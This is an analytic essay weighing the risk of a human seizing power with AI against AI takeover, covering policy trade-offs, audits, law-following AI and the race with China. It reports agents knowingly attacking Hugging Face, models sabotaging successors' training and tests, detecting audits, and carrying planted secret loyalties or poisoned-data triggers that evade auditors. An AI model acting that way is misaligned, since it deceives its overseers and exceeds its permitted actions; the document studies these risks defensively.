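Davidson tells AXRP that established democracies have been very resistant to military coups. They have been less resistant to executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nothing can restrain him. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson's more recent example is Hungary, which became more autocratic as its government removed checks on its power.

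These cases suggest that the president or prime minister of a democracy is more dangerous than its generals, but they don't show how much AI would help such a leader. In Venezuela the struggle went back and forth, and the eventual ruler spent part of it in prison. If AI had given him better strategic advice than his opponents had, he might have won sooner, but opponents with equally good AI might have beaten him. Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very reluctant to help a president break the law. But current law might allow the government to program robot soldiers to follow the president's orders, so the historical record may be least reliable for judging the most dangerous scenarios.

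Only a few organisations develop frontier models, and a small number of people lead each of them. This concentrated access to the most capable AI is one of the more observable conditions for a coup, but it isn't evidence that any of those people intend one.

Secret loyalties are an exception to the lack of experiments, because researchers can train one into a model and see whether anybody finds it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* with three versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They trained each version to favour a particular politician. It was supposed to encourage users towards violence or sabotage when their extreme views could benefit that politician, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant.

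After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right circumstances. The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in five ways, without looking at their internal workings. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served never found the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of situation would trigger it. When auditors knew the politician's name, their most successful method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish the loyal models from normal ones unless it had detailed information.

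Checking the training data was much more effective. An AI monitor could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. But a company leader who controlled the training process could keep auditors away from that data. On the other hand, the models were small, and urging an extremist to commit violence is far simpler than carrying out a coup over several years. The experiment shows that someone can hide a narrow loyalty from outside auditors, but not that a loyalty could survive many generations of models, as the scenario of the ambitious company head requires.

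Milder favouritism has already appeared in a product. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a widely available frontier model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People discovered this, and consulting someone's views is much less serious than serving that person's ambitions. Government testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but they might be less eager to find loyalty to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that every American institution now in a position to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

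### Doubts about a violent AI takeover

Some people who expect AI to surpass humans soon still doubt that it would seize power, including Dean Ball, an analyst at the same think tank and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours soon after he left the White House, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He called the chance of a model turning against humanity "quite low" but gave no number.

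Ball's main reason is that violence is a poor way to gain power. He argues that businesses have been the most successful conquerors of modern times, and that war is expensive and destroys much of what the winner wants. He thinks more intelligent beings tend to look for arrangements that benefit both sides, so an AI that wanted power would probably create enormous economic value.

Ball also doubts that AI could act quickly in the physical world. Military equipment comes from many manufacturers and often can't exchange data. He thinks it could take 15 to 20 years or more to connect it all, and some American nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. While working in government, he saw officials struggling to use AI in the military at all. He expects political leaders, at least in democracies, to keep the important decisions for themselves.

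Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that competition could force armies to hand decisions to AI systems because they would react faster than human commanders. He said an AI that already ran most of the military could take over without an uprising if it stopped taking orders. Wiblin added that a leader who wanted to stay in power would find an obedient AI army attractive. Ball agreed that handing over control without proper oversight would be unwise, and doubted that it would happen.

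Ball's economic argument is weaker than his argument about armies. Trade benefits both sides only while each has something the other wants, and he worries about a future in which most people have little economic value. An AI that became rich peacefully might end up controlling everything people depend on. The old submarines and incompatible equipment he cites in his argument about armies would make a violent takeover harder for an AI, but also for a human using robots to stage a coup. They would do little to prevent a gradual takeover.

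Steckler reaches a similar view after the incidents of 2026. He takes the break-ins seriously but doubts that they foreshadow AI systems overthrowing governments by force, which he thinks is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could cause large disasters without taking power.

### Published estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published on LessWrong and in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, estimates a 23% chance of a human takeover in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The figure comes from intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and the ranges around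 it are wide.

In most of these cases, nonplus expects a head of government among the winners. The most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, because the company would have to get past a government that could see the threat and stop it.

By contrast, Evan Hubinger estimated in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, mentions this figure but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. He gives no probability of his own.

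Hubinger's 10% for AI takeover and nonplus's 23% for human takeover are not directly comparable, so they don't show that human takeover is about twice as likely. The 10% covers a decade and the 23% a century. Hubinger's estimate excludes any AI takeover that people survive, and nonplus's excludes a dictator who captures one country, or an oligarchy of a few hundred people. Most importantly, the 23% applies only if alignment succeeds, which is when AI takeover is least likely.

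A rough calculation shows how much this last point matters. Suppose that superintelligence arrives this century. Let *q* be the chance that developers solve alignment, *h* the chance of a human takeover if they do, and *a* the chance of an AI takeover if they don't. If we ignore human takeovers in the worlds where alignment fails, human takeover is the likelier outcome when

*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *a*.

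With nonplus's 23% for *h*, if an AI takeover would follow half of all failures to solve alignment (*a* = 50%), human takeover is likelier only if the chance of solving alignment, *q*, is above about 68%. If *a* is 20%, the threshold falls to about 47%. Both values of *a* are invented, but neither is extreme, and well-informed people disagree about *q* by more than the gap between the two thresholds.

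The incidents of 2026 are a reason to be less optimistic about *q*, since two leading companies failed to foresee how their own models would behave. They are much weaker evidence about *a*, because a failure of alignment might produce a reckless assistant that people can still switch off. Nobody has good grounds to be confident about which takeover is more likely, and someone who changed their mind about alignment could reasonably reverse the order. The ranking among human candidates is somewhat firmer, because a head of government already commands soldiers and police, whom a company leader would have to overcome.

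## When the ranking changes what policy should do

Officials can often choose well without knowing which kind of takeover is more likely, as long as they know how a policy would affect each risk. People tend to miss this because calling a risk a "priority" can mean that it is more likely, that it has the greater expected harm (its likelihood multiplied by how bad it would be), that too few people are working on it, or that a proposed policy would reduce it a lot. Whether the policy is worth adopting depends only on the last of these, weighted by how bad each outcome would be.

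Suppose human takeover has a 20% chance and AI takeover a 5% chance, and they would be equally bad. The expected harm from human takeover is then four times as great. But if the same budget could lower either the chance of human takeover to 19% or the chance of AI takeover to 3%, it would do more good spent on preventing AI takeover. Likelihood still limits what a policy can achieve, since no policy can take more than five percentage points off a 5% risk.

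Neglect is a good reason for a researcher or donor to choose a problem, because the first people to work on it can usually make the easiest improvements. Davidson relies on this reasoning to argue for working on coups even if human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. But if human takeover is only a tenth as bad, side effects on the risk of AI takeover matter more. A measure that cuts the chance of human takeover by five percentage points would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of AI takeover by more than half a point.

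### A rule for trade-offs

When a measure lowers one risk and raises the other, the rule is to adopt it if

(fall in one risk × badness of that outcome) > (rise in the other risk × badness of that outcome) + other costs.

The other harms are whatever else people lose, such as earlier access to medicines, measured on the same scale of badness. The table applies the rule to three imaginary policies, using invented numbers and setting the other harms to zero.

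| Measure | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of human takeover | Worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | 10% → 6% | 5% → 7% | Human takeover is less than twice as bad as AI takeover |
| Wider access to AI | 10% → 11% | 5% → 3% | Human takeover is more than half as bad as AI takeover |
| Better security | 10% → 9% | 5% → 4% | Always |

Someone who thinks human takeover is one and a half times as bad as AI takeover should adopt all three measures. So should someone who thinks it is only two-thirds as bad, even though they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. A ranking changes the decision only if the measure reduces one risk while increasing the other and the difference in badness is large enough to cross the threshold.

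Some people's values do produce differences that large. A person who mainly fears endless torture might consider human takeover ten times as bad as AI takeover, while one who cares most about survival might consider it a tenth as bad. They would disagree about the slowdown and wider access, but not about security.

A policy's estimated effects deserve at least as much debate as the ranking. If the slowdown added one percentage point to the chance of human takeover, it would be worthwhile unless human takeover was more than four times as bad as AI takeover, but if it added four points, it would not be worthwhile if human takeover was even slightly worse. Nobody has measured effects like these, so officials will usually have to judge only their direction and rough size.

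### How each risk affects the other

A human can't seize power that an AI has already taken, so lowering the risk of AI takeover can raise the risk of human takeover. Suppose that if AI doesn't take over, there is a 10% chance that a human will. If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, the chance of human takeover is 10% of the remaining 90%, or 9%. If developers cut the chance of AI takeover to 6%, the chance of human takeover rises to 10% of 94%, or 9.4%, even though nobody has gained a new way to seize power.

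This is a poor argument against making AI safer, because the chance of avoiding both outcomes rises from 81% to 84.6%. Preventing an AI takeover leaves a one-in-ten chance of human takeover, which is worse only if human takeover is more than ten times as bad as AI takeover. In the slowdown example, this effect explains only about 0.2 points of the two-point rise in the risk of human takeover. The rest must come from the slowdown itself, perhaps because it gives officials new powers, and a better-designed slowdown might avoid that increase.

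A human takeover could also prevent an AI takeover, if the new ruler ended the race between developers. The ugly implication is that someone who thinks a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10%, should apparently welcome a human takeover.

The usurper would probably make AI less safe on his way to power, though the conclusion assumes he would make it safer. He might train models to deceive auditors, deploy them in the army without proper safeguards, and carry out plans he didn't fully understand. Rival countries might keep racing after he won. Also, an AI that hands power to the person who asked for it is probably well aligned, at least with that person. Successful human takeovers would therefore happen mostly where AI takeover was already unlikely, and they would mostly replace futures in which people stayed free.

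### Security, audits and outside evaluators

AI companies could take several measures that might lower both risks. Security is the clearest case, because a spy, a disloyal engineer and a misaligned model could all do harm by secretly changing how a company trains its next model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats of this kind. They argue that companies and governments pay too little attention to integrity, which means keeping a model free of secret or unauthorised changes, as opposed to preventing its theft.

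Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers could plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding just 250 malicious documents to the training data. The remedies Banerjee and Aarne propose include strict limits on access to training, logs that nobody can alter, records of where training data came from, and monitoring of models in use.

The same defences would obstruct a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI agent doing research for a company corrupts its successor's training and sabotages the tests that might reveal this (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). But security must also restrict the company's leaders, because keeping out everyone except the chief executive gives that person the exclusive access a usurper needs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that companies trust nobody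 with access to training by default, including executives.

Audits for secret loyalties overlap only partly with tests for misalignment. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can list the likely ones and check whether a model treats their interests differently from those of comparable people. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes this as an advantage for defenders. The same check would miss an aim that arose by accident, because no one is its beneficiary. Examining a model's training data or internal workings might expose either problem.

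None of these methods is mature. According to the research agenda, harmless-looking data can pass on a hidden trait, a model may detect an audit, and someone with access to training could corrupt the monitoring system as well. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a safety filter. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests for accidental misalignment also failed recently to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

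The agenda recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the company they are testing. A reader objected that research on AI loyalties could also help people who want to plant them. A co-author agreed, and suggested that researchers publish what they learn from models with planted loyalties but not how they made them.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,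 published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

So far, these arrangements look better suited to finding misalignment than to stopping an ambitious executive. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. All four of their areas of study concern what models do rather than what the company's leaders might do with them.

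Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also noted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These limits would hamper any investigation, especially one into a person's plans. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

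Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know they can't fully check the conclusions.

Before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close socially to people at AI companies, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A company's power to dismiss its evaluators matters most for human takeover, because a leader who planned to misuse the models would have a reason to use that power. A company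 that wants to know whether its models are misaligned has a reason to keep good evaluators.

### Obedience, refusal and access

An obedient AI is less likely to take over, but it would also obey someone staging a coup. An AI that refused orders it thought wrong might stop the coup, but it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

Developers could reduce this conflict by building models that refuse bad orders but still let people retrain them or switch them off, much as a soldier who will not fire on a crowd might accept arrest. A usurper could not use such a model as it stood, and its developers could still fix its mistakes. But anyone who controls retraining can remove the model's refusals and give the order again, so refusal protects against human takeover only if no single person can change the model. Companies could require several people to approve any change to training, and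 record each change where outsiders can check it.

Wide access would deny a usurper exclusive use of the best AI, but each way of providing it has a drawback. A company could guarantee access by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but then nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. If the company instead offered the model as an online service, it could watch for trouble and shut the model down, but it could also cut off its critics. Access to several competing services would make users less dependent on any one company without anyone releasing the weights, but it wouldn't help if the companies kept their best models for themselves.

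### AI that obeys the law

Another way to limit obedience is to make AI put the law above its users' orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out this idea in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they want advanced AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the people the agents work for. Human agents already have this duty, which helps stop people from profiting by getting others to break the law for them, and a perfectly obedient AI would remove that protection.

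The proposal works best against an openly illegal coup, because robot soldiers that obeyed the law would refuse an order to arrest the legislature. It would do much less against a leader who had already filled the courts and legislature with loyalists, as in Venezuela. Such a leader could make most orders legal before giving them, and law-abiding AI officials would then carry them out.

It is harder to say what the AI should do when people dispute the law. In a constitutional crisis, the president's lawyers might call an order lawful before any court had ruled on it. An AI that always accepted the lawyers' opinion could not check the president. If it judged for itself, the many copies of one model would in effect decide the constitutional question, which is uncomfortably close to rule by AI. If most robot soldiers waited for a court, a minority loyal to the president could carry out a coup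 in the meantime. Governments would have to decide in advance whose ruling the AI should accept, and make sure that this body could rule within hours.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises further difficulties. Many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to a machine. Large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules written for people, such as bans on market manipulation, so they would have to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. AI systems may also help write laws, so a secretly loyal or misaligned model could help draft the rules that later models obey.

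The proposal adds less protection against AI takeover, because developers would have to instil respect for the law through the same training that might fail to give AI good aims. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest two ways this training could fail. Many OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the rules but did it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation, where it might see no law to break. Still, if training only partly worked and left an AI with strange aims, a firm respect for the law would make that AI much safer.

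Developers also have little reason to wait for a complete solution. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that researchers once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents until there was a credible way to make them safe. Instead, AI agents are already in use even though they do not reliably obey the law.

### Stronger institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on the society that receives AI than on AI itself. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They think resilience,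 meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and should become central. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform.

This position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in democracies, economies and legal systems unprepared for it.

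On this view, strengthening institutions matters more than deciding which takeover to fear, and the decision rule supports this view for many reforms. Well-defended computer networks, courts that can act quickly, and public agencies that can keep working after switching off an AI system would make either takeover harder. They are worth having under any ranking, if they don't cost too much. But a programme of reform doesn't help officials decide whether to accept a measure that lowers one risk and raises the other.

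People who fear AI takeover are likely to reply that AI research could outrun reform. The slowness of human organisations protects us only while humans remain involved, and AI companies have strong reasons to remove them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that about 80% of the time in sessions with its Claude models is spent waiting for human input. They also report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If that happens, a ten-year reform of the courts will come too late.

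Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence for a slower timetable. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well agents do such work and how well they do tasks whose results are easy to check. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Governments can still begin with changes that take months, such as emergency procedures for courts and plans for running essential services without AI, while they work on reforms that take years.

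## Competing with China

Racing China on AI could protect Americans from Chinese dominance, but it would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. Ranking the two dangers might therefore settle whether to race, though the case for racing depends on the size of both effects, which people disagree about.

### The case for racing

The argument has four premises:

1. Leading in AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage.
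2. Control by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be much worse than American control.
3. The faster the United States goes, the less likely Chinese control becomes.
4. The extra risk of AI takeover from going faster matters less than this benefit.

Amodei accepts a cautious form of this argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him writing in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects kept control of their AI anyway, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. In November he repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is one of his reasons for pacing AI development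 instead of stopping it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes the case through two imagined futures. In one, the US government has closed the gaps in its chip export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic argues that such a close race would also harm safety, because companies would rush to release models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. So even someone who mainly fears AI takeover has a reason to want a large American lead, provided the leader uses the extra time to be careful.

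Other Americans are less open to slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even Amodei's limited proposal helps Beijing.

### How large the lead is

Amodei thinks the size of the American lead over China determines how much the United States can slow down without falling behind. Estimates of the lead vary because they measure different things.

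The gap is widest in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Anthropic cites one analysis, based on company plans, which projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that American companies would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its export controls.

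The models themselves are much closer. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Qi. This percentage is hard to interpret because a small difference in test scores can correspond to a large difference in what models can do.

In May Anthropic reported estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called these estimates uncertain. Many leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the best American models are closed. In an analysis that Qi quotes, JPMorgan judged that open Chinese models released over the summer, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the best American models but were still less capable.

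Such comparisons may leave out the strongest models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, and it notes that Chinese companies also seem to be keeping their best models closed. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems could therefore be larger or smaller than it looks.

America's advantage in compute should give it a lead of more than a few months. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. Anthropic blames the smaller actual lead on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

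If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American work, slower American progress would give them less to copy. A six-week American delay might then shorten the American lead by less than six weeks. But if China kept up its present pace, a delay of several months could erase most or all of the lead.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei doesn't explain what a lead consists of or how it would turn into military domination. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and government offices. A lead might also last only until the next release. Producing drones takes more than a better model, since they also require minerals, factories, engineers and military units that know how to use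 them. Bauschard would take a specific gap more seriously, such as an ability to launch cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

This is a strong objection to worrying about a benchmark lead of a few months, but recursive self-improvement could make such a lead matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that fully automated AI research might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The paper also suggests ways superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence, such as locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or stopping missiles in flight. A country that could do this might attack a nuclear power without fearing retaliation.

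Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities jumped suddenly and it could overcome rivals' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could match it or intervene to stop it. Nobody knows whether AI will meet these conditions.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest, so it dislikes the word "race", which suggests a finish line. If Anthropic is right, a country that fell a few months behind could catch up, and Americans would have less reason to accept a higher risk of AI takeover to stay ahead.

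### Whether Chinese control would be much worse

The CCP already uses AI to censor speech and to watch ethnic minorities, including through facial recognition in Xinjiang. Anthropic argues that AI could remove the party's need for human enforcers and allow repression on a far greater scale. An entrenched CCP might also make its current moral and political views permanent. The objection is to China's system of government, not to Chinese culture, much of which democratic Taiwan shares.

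Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also doubts that they would be as careful about safety. It reports that only three of China's 13 leading AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are better evidence about misuse than about AI takeover, because a model that helps criminals may still obey its owner.

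The difference might be smaller, for two reasons. A party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong motive to prevent any AI from taking it, though officials who discovered a problem might be afraid to report it. A regime that no longer feared rebellion might also relax some of its daily repression, although secure authoritarian governments have seldom loosened their control much.

A more serious problem is that "American control" may not mean control by American democracy. Katzke and Futerman prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China, as long as the United States remains democratic. But they warn that a single company, project leader or part of the security establishment might control the first superintelligence. Racing would make this more likely, because developers would work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

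How much worse Chinese control would be than an American victory can depend heavily on the chance of a takeover within the United States. Suppose Chinese control has a badness of 100, rule by an American usurper 80, and a free United States 0. If an American victory had a 25% chance of producing a usurper, its expected badness would be 20, and Chinese control would be five times as bad. At 75%, the expected badness would be 60, and Chinese control would be less than twice as bad.

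Chinese control would probably be worse than American control, but how much worse depends on whether American institutions could restrain whoever won. The estimate by nonplus is a reason to take both dangers seriously, because its most likely routes to human takeover include one through an autocracy and one through a democracy.

### The Manhattan Trap

Proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence often invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it extremely dangerous. They grant these assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

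On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres would be very hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

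If Chinese spies could steal American research, racing would speed up China's programme as well. Good security would prevent this, but it would give China more reason to attack.

The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system could gain a decisive advantage over every army and every rival AI only if it improved extremely fast. At that speed, control methods that worked on earlier versions might fail before anyone could develop new ones. Competition would make this worse by drawing money and staff away from safety research.

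Even if the developers kept control, they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so a country that raced China to protect democracy could lose its own.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race to superintelligence. It need not persuade someone who wants only an ordinary technological edge, which Katzke and Futerman say doesn't require such a race. But that person has to give up the claim that whoever comes second will be permanently subjugated, which makes the race seem urgent.

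Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

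The weak point is the assumption that governments want security rather than dominance. A government that wanted to rule others might race even if it trusted its rival to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues are also sceptical of restraint because armies want the capabilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first.

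The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it secretly, by bribing or blackmailing an employee to corrupt the training data, or by hacking the computers so that the finished model performed badly. If this failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply with cyberweapons, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Defending against this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and they add that spies could still get inside.

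"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the major powers can already deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, whether or not they realise it. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake. The threat of sabotage could restrain a country about to lose control of its AI as well as one about to use AI for conquest, so it might appeal both to people who rank takeover as the greater risk and to people who rank misuse higher.

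The main objection is that it may be hard to tell when to carry out the threat. AI research can speed up gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. A rival government would have to decide, from incomplete intelligence, when this became a bid for dominance. Waiting too long would make the threat useless, and acting too early could start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman's account of a pre-emptive strike shows how such a war might start, because the attacker would be gambling that the other side also wanted to keep the conflict small.

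Sabotage could also make AI less safe. Corrupted training data might make a model behave unpredictably rather than just perform badly. Strict security protects a model from spies, disloyal employees and misaligned agents, but it would also make quiet sabotage harder, which might leave a frightened rival with only the more violent options. Deterrence may still discourage the most reckless projects, but it gives little assurance that racing is safe.

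### What safety rules would cost

Americans often argue that AI safety rules would hand the race to China. Alexander tested this claim against the most discussed AI safety bills of 2025, including California's SB 53, which is now law. The bills mainly require large AI companies to publish safety policies, test their models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, report dangerous results to the government and protect whistleblowers.

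Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs, and he added another 1% for stricter rules later. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. He thought the rules might even help the United States, because security requirements would make it harder for China to steal models.

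Alexander's estimate is rough and based partly on private conversations, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. It covers only rules about testing and disclosure. A speed limit on AI development would slow progress far more, since that is its purpose, so people can accept Alexander's figures and still oppose such a limit.

### Export controls

The US government restricts sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. Alexander thought these restrictions mattered much more than safety rules. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government also allowed sales of one of Nvidia's better chips, the advantage would fall to about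 two to one.

Enforcement is incomplete. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. Chinese companies can also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, because the law covers chip sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

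Reuters reported that month that the US government had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* noted. Alexander had complained that some of the people who most strongly opposed safety rules because of China also supported selling China chips.

Racers support export controls because these enlarge the American lead. Some people who want AI development to slow down support them because they hold back one competitor without speeding up the other. If, as Amodei holds, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, a larger lead also allows a longer delay. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, supports export controls even though it criticises Anthropic's commitment to racing and objects to Amodei's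 adversarial tone. Chips that report their location would help to catch smugglers and could also help countries to check compliance with an agreement to pause.

Controls improve safety only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety work. If American companies spent that time racing one another, the controls would affect who took the risk but wouldn't reduce it.

Critics often say that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Alexander replies that China was determined to do this anyway and that it expects to need about ten years. A greater danger is that China might act before it falls too far behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. More successful controls would strengthen this temptation.

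### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei on 14 September, two days after his essay appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should develop AI openly and inclusively, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. The reply came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, at which they were expected to discuss AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

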